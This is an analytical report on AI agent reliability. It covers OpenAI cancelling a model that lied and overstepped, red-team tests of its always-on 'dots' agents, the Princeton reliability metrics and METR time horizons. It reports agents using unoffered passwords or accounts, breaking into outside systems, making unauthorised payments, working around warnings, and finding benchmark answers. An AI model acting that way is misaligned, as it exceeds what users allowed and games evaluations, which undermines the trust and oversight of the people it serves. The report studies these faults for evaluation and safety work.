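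OpenAI had to weigh these faults against a more capable product. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) describes the model as an expected major improvement, especially at handling tasks without human help. However, the reports of the cancellation include no measured gain in completed tasks.

Persistence may have produced both the capability and the fault. OpenAI had already linked Sol's overstepping to its persistence, which an agent needs to finish a long job alone. If a website rejects a form, a persistent agent tries another method and often succeeds, but sometimes it does so by using a saved password or a different account that the user never offered. An agent that stops at every obstacle avoids this but leaves much of the job to the user. Developers can try to teach a model which methods are acceptable, and Astra's results suggest that OpenAI made progress on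 this between July and September. Some of that progress was evidently lost with GPT-6.1.

#### A bar without a number

OpenAI referred to a bar, but Jain's reported statements don't include a score for the model or a threshold that it missed. OpenAI updated the GPT-6 Astra card the day after the confirmation, and the card's change log has no entry for GPT-6.1.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 even though it overstepped more than the model before it, so at that point the company was not holding back every model that got worse in this way. It may set a maximum rate for each fault or weigh the results case by case, or it may have become stricter over the summer. Kanchwala describes several incidents since July in which OpenAI's models broke into outside systems, and reports that a week before the cancellation the company announced a temporary halt to training its top models on tasks with external tools.

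Without figures, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how bad GPT-6.1 was. If it had received 50% more serious flags than GPT-6 Astra on the 54,218 replayed tasks, it would have had 51, still well below the 73 for Sol, which OpenAI had released in July. The company may therefore have cancelled a model that was safer than one it had recently released, or one that was far worse than both Astra and Sol. A useful threshold would specify the test, the number of tasks and the highest acceptable number of serious faults. OpenAI would also have to set it before seeing the results, because otherwise it could choose a threshold that a promising product just meets.

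Jackson (2026) argues in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that OpenAI decided correctly but that no private company should make such decisions. A developer gains financially from having the best model on the market, and some users responded to the news by promising to switch to Anthropic. Jackson wants governments to assess models before release. However, OpenAI knows far more about its models than any official does, so an outside assessor would need the company's test results and an agreed standard to compare them with. Publishing both would be a sensible first step whether companies or governments make the decision.

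According to Jackson, OpenAI said that despite the cancellation, it would build future versions of GPT-6 on the same base while trying to correct the faults.

### Dots

On September 29 OpenAI launched dots, which it describes as "always-on agents built to handle everything". Each dot has its own computer and browser in the cloud and can use the tools a user connects. It handles recurring work, often passes parts of a job to other agents, and follows up with the user through ChatGPT, text message, email or Slack. A new time budget setting guides how long it works.

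OpenAI had just cancelled a model partly because it continued working without permission, and dots are designed to work unprompted for long periods. GPT-6 Astra was the safer of the two models on the faults Jain named. But dots give it more time, more accounts and more chances to overstep than a coding session does, so OpenAI tested them separately and added an appendix to the card.

#### Permissions and warnings

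OpenAI wrote a confirmation policy for dots and gave it higher priority than the policy in Codex. Dots also use auto-review, in which a second model checks certain commands and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. In early testing, people acting as attackers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and asked for confirmation. OpenAI revised the policy and retested selected scenarios, including some in which a tester had told the dot never to ask permission. The revised policy dealt with the problems in those scenarios.

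OpenAI acknowledges that some known vulnerabilities remain. It considered the launch appropriate because attackers typically needed a lot of preparation and either very permissive instructions from the user or advanced techniques. Very permissive instructions may not be rare. Advertising a product as able to handle everything encourages people to give it broad instructions, and users who dislike being interrupted have a reason to tell it not to ask before acting.

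OpenAI tested auto-review on sessions from its employees' dots, which it edited so that an action was no longer allowed, for example by deleting the words that had permitted it. It made 30 cases in each of six categories. The reviewer did slightly worse when it was unclear what the user had authorised, which was also the problem when Muse gave a seller's address to a buyer.

#### What the tests of dots can support

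Several tests produced few or no failures. The upper bounds below are calculated from the number of episodes, as for the error-free trials discussed earlier.

| Test of dots | Episodes | Failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission or scope changes during a task | 49 | 4 | 18% |
| Explicit permission changes only | 17 | 0 | 16% |
| Misleading notifications that encourage wrong actions | 151 | 0 | 2% |
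| Inbox containing malicious emails | 100 | 0 | 3% |

The 17 explicit changes are part of the 49. OpenAI considered the intended limits somewhat ambiguous in the four failures, so the true result may be better than it looks. In the last test, each dot received 500 emails, including 166 attacks. Counting all 16,600 attack emails as separate trials would lower the bound to about 0.02% per email. But the emails in one inbox reached the same agent in the same session, so it is safer to base the bound on the 100 inboxes.

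In the most important test for an agent that never stops, OpenAI gave each dot a first task, then five or ten related tasks, then a final one. What the dot was allowed to do often changed between tasks without the user saying so, and the dot had to work out the limits from business records, earlier decisions and common sense. No dot caused a severe breach. Moderate violations, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, occurred in 8.6% of the shorter sequences and 19.7% of the longer ones.

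The increase is larger than the extra tasks alone would explain. If every task carried the same independent risk, a rate of 8.6% over seven tasks would mean about 1.3% per task and about 14% over twelve tasks, but OpenAI observed 19.7%. The later tasks may be riskier because the dot has accumulated more information and more permissions that no longer apply. The card doesn't give the number of sequences for this result, so part of the gap could be chance. OpenAI found that an explicit reasoning budget improved the results on the longer sequences, but did not state in its text by how much.

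A dot that works for months could go through hundreds of tasks, many more than the twelve in this test. OpenAI tested time budgets of up to a year, but it simulated the time by giving the model a clock and a way to wait. The length of the budget made little difference on most measures. Astra worked around warnings in 15.0% of runs with a one-year budget, compared with 17.2% with a four-minute budget. OpenAI cautioned that the model had spent less simulated time on its tasks in the one-year setting, so the lower figure may only reflect less effort.

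The appendix also contains a test closer to plain question answering. OpenAI switched off the search tool, gave models questions that would normally require a web search, and counted how often their final answers didn't mention that search was unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, this happened in 77.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers and 1.6% of Astra's. Astra's rate was about 3% under most of the time budgets. This improvement probably matters more to users of dots than a higher trivia score would, because a user who gets a morning summary from an agent needs to know whether it managed to look anything up.

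A live demonstration would add very little to this evidence, because a single run is compatible with very different failure rates. An agent that fails one time in 20 has a 5% chance of failing on stage, and one that fails 19 times in 20 has the same chance of a perfect demonstration. Stalling is also among the mildest failures, because a stalled agent sends and buys nothing. An audience would be much less likely to notice a dot carrying private details from one job into another.

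### Learning from release, or withdrawing the product

OpenAI defends gradual release by arguing that a company learns things from real use that it can't learn from tests. In the GPT-5.6 card, it described its approach to cyber misuse safeguards as "starting conservatively and improving based on what we learn from real-world use". OpenAI's own methods partly support this argument. Deployment simulation works only because people have already used an earlier model, and it is a better guide to ordinary work than any invented test. Rare faults may also appear only after many thousands of tasks.

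OpenAI did not need customers to discover the faults discussed here. It found Sol's overstepping through simulation and its employees' own use, and it found both of GPT-6.1's regressions in internal tests. The need to learn from users can justify exposing them to faults that nobody could have found otherwise, but it is a much weaker reason to ship a fault that the company has already measured.

OpenAI could answer that it knew the fault existed but not how often customers would encounter it. Both cards warn that results from its own staff don't directly measure what will happen after release, because outside users use the models differently. A limited release could measure how often the fault occurs, but only if OpenAI counts the failures, compares them with its forecast and is ready to stop the release. After releasing GPT-5.5, it changed its method before it could make that comparison,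 so it learned less from the release than it might have.

In October 2026 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for open-ended agents to be withdrawn. OpenAI's own results can be used to support that position. Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim needs stated operating conditions. An agent built to handle everything has none, and nobody can draw a fair sample from all the things people might ask a dot to do, so even 151 tests without a failure are weak evidence of how it will handle the next unusual request. Violations also rose over longer sequences, which suggests that short tests may understate the risk of continuous use.

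The best argument against withdrawal is that the harm depends less on how many kinds of request an agent accepts than on what it can do without approval. A dot that can read and draft anything, but needs the user's approval to pay, send or delete, is still open-ended, yet its worst mistakes would mostly be bad drafts. Withdrawal would remove this useful product along with the dangerous one. Further work can also reduce faults of this kind, since Astra, which came two months after Sol, received less than half as many serious flags.

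This reply holds only if the agent can't bypass the button. Dots' confirmation policy is an instruction that a model has to follow, and auto-review relies on a second model's judgement. Both can fail if a model makes a mistake, unlike the separation of Replit's databases, which works however the model behaves. A user who gets dozens of requests a day may also start approving them without reading them, so the developer has to reserve the button for actions that matter.

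Judging by OpenAI's figures, payments may be the place to start. In the simulated workplaces, Astra with its confirmation policy took no destructive actions but still made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of cases. Payments are also easy to control from outside the model, because a bank or payment service can refuse any charge the user has not approved. A developer could keep that control in place until it has published data from a limited release on how often its agent tries to spend money without asking.

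## The Princeton experiment on agent reliability

OpenAI designs the tests for its own agents and decides which results to publish. Outsiders can compare different companies' models only if someone runs the same tests on all of them. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University did this for 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They found that accuracy, the share of tasks an agent completes correctly, had risen much faster than reliability.

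### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

The researchers took their idea of reliability from industries where failures can kill people, such as aviation, nuclear power and rail signalling. Engineers there ask whether a system behaves the same way each time (consistency), keeps working when conditions get worse (robustness), fails in ways people can anticipate (predictability) and limits the damage when it fails (safety). The researchers split these four dimensions into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

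| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)^2, where p is the share of runs that succeed |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often they use each type of action |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 minus the edits needed to turn one run's sequence of actions into another's, as a share of the longer sequence |
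| Consistency | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the average variation in cost, time and similar quantities, relative to their means |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with injected faults divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Robustness | Environment | The same ratio with changed data formats and tool names |
| Robustness | Wording | The same ratio with reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
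| Predictability | Discrimination | The chance that the agent was more confident about a random success than about a random failure |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (c − y)^2, where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of violations, counting only tasks that had any |

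#### Consistent success and consistent failure

Outcome consistency on a task is scored as (2p − 1)^2, where p is the agent's success rate over repeated attempts. An agent that succeeds on half its attempts scores 0, the worst possible result, and one that succeeds on 80% scores 0.36. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, as does an agent that always fails.

The researchers chose this formula to separate consistency from ability. Suppose two agents are each 80% accurate. One always completes the same 80% of its tasks and always fails the rest, so it scores 1. The other has an 80% chance of completing each task, so it scores 0.36. Pass^k also separates these agents, but consistent failure does not raise an agent's score on it.

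One of the two action metrics compares the mix of actions an agent uses across runs, and the other compares their order. If an agent searches, reads, calculates and answers in one run, then searches, calculates, reads and answers in the next, it scores 1 for the mix. It scores only 0.5 for order, because turning one sequence into the other takes two edits to a four-step sequence. A change in order matters to an auditor who has to check what the agent did, but much less to a customer who only wants the right result.

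#### Confidence

An agent can do better on calibration than on discrimination, or the reverse. For example, an agent that succeeds on 70% of its tasks and always reports 70% confidence is well calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish its successes from its failures. A second agent with the same success rate, which reports 95% when it has succeeded and 30% when it has failed, distinguishes them perfectly but is less well calibrated, since it fails every task it rates at 30%.

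| Metric | Always 70% | 95% after a success, 30% after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Discrimination | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Brier score | 0.79 | 0.97 |

The first agent is perfectly calibrated, but a user can't tell from its confidence which results to check. The second agent is slightly miscalibrated, but a user who checked every result with confidence below 50% would find all the failures. The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to separate successes from failures, so the researchers use it as their predictability score.

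#### Why safety stays out of the average

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers report safety separately. They multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations, then subtract the result from 1. Low-severity violations count as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1.

Averaging safety with other dimensions would obscure rare catastrophes. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% has a safety score of 0.99. If safety were one of four equally weighted dimensions, those catastrophes would lower the overall score by only 0.0025. Rabanser and colleagues instead treat any fall in safety as a breach of a hard limit, which good scores on other dimensions cannot offset.

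The same concern applies within the average the paper uses. Outcome consistency, meaning whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, is a third of the consistency score, which is a third of the total. It therefore makes up only a ninth of the overall score.

### The tests

The group used two benchmarks. GAIA consists of questions that people find fairly simple but that take several steps, such as browsing the web, reading a spreadsheet or running code. One question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. People typically get more than 90% right. The researchers used 165 of these questions. The grader accepts only the expected answer, allowing for small differences in format.

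The other benchmark was the airline part of τ-bench, where agents change bookings and issue refunds for simulated customers. It measures whether agents take the right actions, while GAIA measures whether they can find answers by using tools. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the group used only the remaining 26.

Each agent attempted each task five times under the same conditions. Where a model allowed it, the researchers turned off random sampling, so the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding and server load. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. In another set of runs, the researchers changed the format of dates, times and field names.

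For the fault test, the researchers' software interfered with each tool call with a probability of 20%, imitating timeouts, server errors and lost connections. According to the published pseudocode, most of these faults never reached the agent, because the software retried a failed call up to three times, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail only 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so the agent would see a fault in about 2% of calls. An agent making 20 calls would have about a one-in-three chance of seeing at least one fault.

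After each task, the researchers had the agent rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They also used GPT-4o to check the logs for violations of that benchmark's rules.

### Accuracy and reliability over two years

The *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, gives average scores across both benchmarks. Accuracy ranged from 17% to 80% across the 15 models, but overall reliability ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. The table compares newer models with older ones from the same company. The Gemini scores come from Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google, and the GPT scores come from its *Benchmark* page for GAIA and the pages *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

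| Models and benchmark | Accuracy | Overall reliability | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro → 3.1 Pro, GAIA | 52.5% → 76.2% | 0.78 → 0.82 | 0.73 → 0.83 | 0.71 → 0.79 | 0.75 → 0.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash → 3.5 Flash, GAIA | 46.7% → 79.2% | 0.74 → 0.84 | 0.73 → 0.84 | 0.63 → 0.79 | 0.77 → 0.57 |
| GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.5, GAIA | 33.2% → 62.8% | 0.72 → 0.79 | 0.58 → 0.60 | 0.81 → 0.88 | 0.80 → 0.76 |
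| Gemini 2.5 Pro → 3.1 Pro, τ-bench | 71.8% → 82.1% | 0.81 → 0.86 | 0.66 → 0.79 | 0.77 → 0.83 | 0.67 → 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash → 3.5 Flash, τ-bench | 59.0% → 80.8% | 0.72 → 0.86 | 0.73 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.81 | 0.53 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.5, τ-bench | 60.3% → 79.5% | 0.81 → 0.89 | 0.80 → 0.83 | 0.73 → 0.89 | 0.57 → 0.72 |

Reliability rose by fewer points than accuracy in every row, but the two scales aren't directly comparable. Even a weak agent gets a high reliability score, which leaves less room for improvement. Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest model, scored 0.69 on reliability with an average accuracy of 17%.

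A fairer comparison is how much of the remaining shortfall each newer model removed. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.5 Flash, failures on τ-bench fell from 41% to 19% of runs and the shortfall from perfect reliability fell from 0.28 to 0.14, so both roughly halved. On GAIA, the same change of model cut failures by about 60% but the reliability shortfall by less than 40%. For the two Pro models on GAIA, failures halved while the reliability shortfall shrank by only about a fifth. Reliability therefore clearly lagged behind the success rate on GAIA, but the lag was much smaller on τ-bench.

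Reliability improved more on τ-bench, where agents change bookings, which is some evidence against the view that developers must perfect answers before they let agents act. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that agents behave consistently more easily on τ-bench because they have a narrow set of tools, whereas an agent searching the open web can go wrong in more ways. An agent that works in one airline's booking system may therefore be ready before a general research assistant.

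#### Consistency

Outcome consistency remained a weakness even in new models. GPT-5.5 scored 0.60 on GAIA, so on at least two in five questions it succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. The newer Gemini models did better, but a score of 0.84 still implies mixed results on at least one question in six.

A high score alone is weak evidence of an agent's value. On GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.84, the same as Gemini 3.5 Flash, although it answered only 12.9% of the questions correctly. It mostly failed on the same questions every time.

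The agents took similar types of action from run to run but in varying order. On GAIA, the newer Gemini Pro varied more than its predecessor in both the types and the order of its actions, so its overall consistency rose by only 0.04 although its outcome consistency rose by 0.10. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. The researchers think large models have more ways to solve a task, so their attempts can differ more.

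#### Robustness

Most agents coped well with faults and changed formats, no doubt partly because the tests were gentle. Exceptions included GPT-5.2, which lost more than a third of its accuracy on GAIA when the researchers injected faults.

Rewording caused more trouble. On GAIA, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.69 for handling reworded questions, meaning its accuracy fell from 47% to about 32% when the same questions contained typos and abbreviations. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.88. A demonstration that uses a polished prompt can therefore overstate how well an agent will handle requests typed on a phone.

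Some of these losses may have occurred because the paraphrases changed the request. In one example, from a stronger rewording setting than the study normally used, a customer's "3 checked bags" became a few bags, "three total". An agent that then asks how many bags to check, or books the wrong number, is responding to that change.

#### Confidence

Newer models were generally better calibrated, but higher accuracy can improve calibration even if an agent gets no better at judging when it is right. If an agent always reports 95% confidence, its calibration score would rise from 0.52 to 0.84 as its accuracy rose from 47% to 79%, the difference between the two Flash models on GAIA. Accuracy alone can't explain GPT-5.5's score of 0.88 on GAIA, because an agent with the same 63% accuracy would score only 0.68 if it always reported 95% confidence.

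Discrimination did not improve on GAIA and sometimes got worse. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.57 there and 0.52 on τ-bench, not much better than the 0.5 that guessing would give. Its Brier score on τ-bench was 0.82, but it would have scored 0.84 if it had reported its average success rate of 81% every time.

This limits a common plan for making agents safe, in which the agent works alone when it is confident and asks the user when it is not. Under this plan, Gemini 3.5 Flash would ask about some tasks it had done correctly and fail to ask about many it had got wrong. GPT-5.5 scored better, at 0.72 on τ-bench, but in more than a quarter of comparisons it was still no more confident about a success than about a failure.

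The researchers asked agents for their confidence only after the task was over. That is too late for a purchase, because the agent would need to recognise the danger before it paid. The study did not test this earlier judgement, which may be harder because the agent has seen less at that point.

Calibration scores also penalize underconfidence and overconfidence equally. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model whose confidence was consistently too low on GAIA. An underconfident agent may ask too many questions, but this usually causes its user fewer problems than overconfidence does.

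#### Safety

Agents became much better at following rules. Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in 64% of runs, based on the compliance score of 0.36 in Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6%. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across the models. OpenAI later tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplaces and also found more trouble with transactions than with deletions.

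Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity, but the τ-bench scores look worse. GPT-5.5's harm score of 0.40 means that its violations had an average severity of 0.6, above the 0.5 that the study assigns to a medium violation. However, that score is based on only about five runs.

### How far to trust the scores

The small amount of data is a serious limitation, especially on τ-bench. The paper reports five runs per task, but the dashboard's τ-bench scores are consistent with three. Five runs of 26 tasks would be 130 attempts, and no whole number of successes out of 130 gives GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5%. Three runs would be 78 attempts, and 62 successes out of 78 is 79.5%. With three runs, GPT-5.5's outcome consistency corresponds to 21 tasks with the same result every time and five with mixed results. For GPT-5.2 the numbers are 20 and six, so the apparent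 gain in consistency is a difference of one task.

Running each task only a few times also makes agents look more consistent than they are, because an agent can get the same result every time by luck. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every run should score 0 for outcome consistency, but on average it would score 0.20 with five runs per task and 0.33 with three.

An earlier version of the study contained a mistake in this metric. Its formula overestimated the variance of pass-or-fail results, so any task that passed in some runs and failed in others scored 0. A task with four successes in five runs now scores 0.36. *New Paper*, an essay by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan on that earlier version, reported outcome consistency between 30% and 75%. The dashboard's averages now range from 0.55 to 0.87, although the set of models has also changed. Four readers were able to find the error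 independently because the group had published its formula.

The group also found that agents could sometimes reach GAIA's answers, either in a file they could open or in online copies of the benchmark. The researchers removed the answers from the file and blocked the common online copies before the final version. They report that the general trend held after all these corrections.

The study is also limited because the researchers used one scaffold per benchmark. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools and passes it the results, and the choice of scaffold can matter greatly. When the same group tested Claude Opus 4.5 on a different benchmark, the model did drastically better with Claude Code than with the group's own scaffold, according to Princeton University's *CORE-Bench Hard* page. The study therefore can't show how reliable a product such as ChatGPT agent is, since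 its maker adds its own tools, prompts and approval steps.

The safety scores depend on the judgments of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, about the work of much newer models. The researchers acknowledge that an AI judge can itself be unreliable and plan to check its verdicts against people's. Until they do, a fall in recorded violations could be partly due to GPT-4o missing some.

Rabanser and colleagues also argue that their metrics could have exposed several well-known failures before release, including Replit's deleted database, Operator's purchase and a New York City chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice. The claim is plausible for the chatbot if it often gave different answers to the same question. It is less convincing for rare faults, which 78 test runs would usually miss. A test would also need a rule against the particular mistake, and such a rule is easier to write after the mistake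 has happened.

### Whether greater capability will be enough

An agent with 100% accuracy is reliable by definition, because it is perfectly consistent and can always report full confidence. One could therefore object that reliability needs no separate study, since a sufficiently capable agent will also be reliable.

The objection also partly holds below 100% accuracy. An agent with 95% accuracy must score at least 0.81 for outcome consistency, and one with 99% accuracy must score at least 0.96, because too few failures remain to produce much variation. At 79%, roughly the best accuracy in the study, the minimum is only 0.34. High enough accuracy therefore does ensure consistency, but the tested agents were well short of that level.

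Accuracy does not measure how serious an agent's remaining failures are. Two agents might each fail once in 100 tasks, but one leaves a form unfinished while the other pays the wrong person. A high score on ordinary test questions also would not guarantee good results when users word their requests differently. Rabanser and colleagues expect benchmarks to keep getting harder as models improve, keeping perfect accuracy out of reach for the foreseeable future.

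In their essay, Rabanser and colleagues say they think unattended agents in high-stakes work need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stops being a separate concern. They doubted that agents based on language models were on track for this. They considered whether they were too pessimistic, since agents would have reached perfect reliability in about three years if the trend at the time had continued in a straight line. They rejected that forecast because they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before.

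OpenAI's later results give some reason for optimism. When the company replayed its employees' coding tasks, the grader flagged serious oversteps in only about 0.06% of GPT-6 Astra's responses. The model was already within the range for that one kind of failure, but the figure excludes wrong and unfinished work, which the essay's target would include.

### Newer models and related studies

The newest model in the study is Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May 2026. The study does not cover GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, the Gemini 4 models, Claude Opus 5 and its successors, or any version of Claude Fable. The group had no chance to test Claude Opus 4.8. In late November 2026 the dashboard still listed the same 15 agents, so its scores are for models that the leading companies have since replaced.

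Claude Fable 5, a newer and much stronger model, still gave different answers to the same request in a later study, *Discovering Models for Experimental Quantum Systems with Agentic AI* (2026). An agent built on the model planned the analysis of physics experiments, starting 30 times from the same document. Agreement between the plans on which physical models to consider was 0.61 for one experiment and 0.86 for the other. Agreement on methods of analysis was 0.66 and 0.68. These scores measure the overlap between plans, not success, so they aren't comparable with outcome consistency. Some variety may help a scientist who wants several ideas.

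Other researchers have also used repeated testing. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) applies it to medical agents, where one run shows only whether the agent was right that time. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) studies whether agents use tools in the same way when given the same request. It cites Mehta and colleagues, who found that inconsistency predicts failure in agents that answer questions by searching. If this holds for other kinds of agents, a developer could run an agent several times on a copy of the data and ask the user whenever the results differ. This would be a useful alternative to relying on the agent's own confidence, although it multiplies the cost of running the agent and would not catch one that makes the same mistake every time.

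These studies use different tasks and measures, so they do not replicate the Princeton results. Wan and colleagues provide the closest support. Their 19 models, which included GPT-5.5, also differed far more in how often they succeeded on every attempt at a task than in how often they succeeded at least once.

### Thresholds before release

Rabanser and colleagues want an agent to reach minimum scores before it leaves a pilot, much as an aircraft must be certified before it carries passengers. They also want stricter requirements for unattended agents than for assistants whose work a person reviews.

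How much more reliable an unattended agent must be than an assistant depends on how carefully the user reviews the assistant's work. If an assistant is right 99% of the time and the user catches nine in ten of its errors, 99.9% of the finished work is right. To match that, an agent doing the same job alone would need a tenth of the assistant's error rate. But if the user approves everything without reading it, the assistant should meet the same standard as the unattended agent.

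The group compares its proposal with the targets in older industries. The last column of the table below shows how many independent trials without a failure would support each target at 95% confidence.

| System | Target | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Unattended agent in high-stakes work, lower figure | Success in 99.9% of tasks | About 3,000 tasks |
| Unattended agent in high-stakes work, upper figure | Success in 99.999% of tasks | About 300,000 tasks |
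| Industrial safety system at the strictest level, SIL 4, as the paper gives it | Dangerous failure probability below 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 trials |
| Aircraft | One catastrophic failure per billion flight hours | About 3 billion flight hours |

The aviation figure covers only catastrophic failures, whereas the targets for agents cover every failed task, including harmless ones. Aviation also sets limits by severity and allows minor faults far more often than ones that could destroy the aircraft. An agent could likewise have a loose limit for clumsy drafts and a very strict one for errors in payments and deletions.

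Nobody can test an aircraft for 3 billion hours (more than 300,000 years), so aircraft makers and regulators also rely on knowing how each part can fail and on backup systems that take over when it does. Agent developers can't yet analyse a language model this way, but controls outside the model, such as a bank's check on payments, can serve as a backup.

The Princeton study does not propose a minimum score for any metric, and its scores would make poor thresholds by themselves. An agent that always failed would pass any requirement for outcome consistency, so a developer would also have to set a minimum accuracy, or use pass^k, which reflects both accuracy and consistency. The researchers warn that developers could tune agents to raise the scores without fixing the underlying faults, or release a product too early just because it scored well.

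Rabanser and colleagues concede that an engineer's guarantee requires an agreed definition of failure and stated operating conditions, and that general-purpose agents have neither. A developer can supply both by narrowing the product. For example, if an agent may only reorder groceries from two shops, up to €100 a week, the developer can describe its job and could test it on 3,000 realistic orders before letting it buy anything unattended.

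## METR's time horizons: how the required success rate changes the claim

Rabanser and colleagues want agents to reach minimum scores before release, but an agent can reach a given success rate on short tasks and miss it on long ones. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures how success depends on task length. An agent's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a skilled human takes, at which a fitted curve predicts that the agent will succeed at a chosen rate. METR's best-known chart uses a rate of 50%, but the same agents have far shorter horizons at the higher rates people would want from software that spends their money.

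### From timed tasks to a horizon

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it first pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that one person finishes in one hour and another in four counts as a two-hour task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, count 228 tasks in the suite that METR used until the autumn of 2026, typically with about four human attempts each. METR had no valid human time for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it used a value from an expert.

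METR then runs the agent six times on each task, and a program scores each result. Staff also look for runs in which the agent passed by exploiting the scoring program. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is h × 4^(−1/β), which is a quarter of h if β is 1.

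The horizon measures task length by how long people take, not how long an agent works. Agents usually finish several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A 50% horizon describes success across tasks of that length, and the success rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

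### The newest figures and their uncertainty

METR published its latest update on November 20, 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR's staff acknowledge that capabilities are hard to measure at this range. The full title of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

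The uncertainty was already large in February, when METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour figure literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The suite had few very long tasks, the human completion times for many of those were guesses, and the best models already solved most of the suite. In May, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. The November update added much longer tasks, but their human completion times are also partly estimates.

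Errors in measuring how long tasks take people affect the length of the time horizons more than their growth rate. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A buyer can therefore trust the claim that agents are improving quickly more than the claim that an agent can do a 12-hour job.

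### What a higher success rate does to the headline

METR's published 80% horizons are much shorter than its 50% ones. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about two hours, while *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) puts its 80% horizon at 25 minutes.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a rule for converting a time horizon at one success rate into a horizon at another. The rule applies the formula for independent steps to time. It assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, where minutes measure how long the task takes a human. The agent's success rate then falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and the 50% horizon is its half-life.

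Under this model, the horizon at success rate p is the 50% horizon multiplied by ln p / ln 0.5.

| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Horizon if the 50% figure is 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 10 hours |
| 80% | 0.32 | 3.2 hours |
| 90% | 0.15 | 1.5 hours |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 9 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.0014 | 52 seconds |

If the model still held at a 99.9% success rate, which Rabanser and colleagues want for unattended high-stakes work, an agent with a headline time horizon of ten hours would reach that rate only on tasks that take a person less than a minute.

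The 99% horizon is about six doublings behind the 50% horizon, so faster doubling shortens the wait for reliability. At the seven-month doubling time that METR first reported, agents would reach a 99% success rate on ten-hour tasks about 42 months after they first reached 50%. At 3.6 months per doubling, the wait would be about 22 months.

### Ord's model against the measured figures

Ord's model predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found a lower ratio, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

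| Model and date of estimate | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| o3, 2025 | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.22 |
| GPT-5, 2025 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, March 2026 | 55 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.36 |

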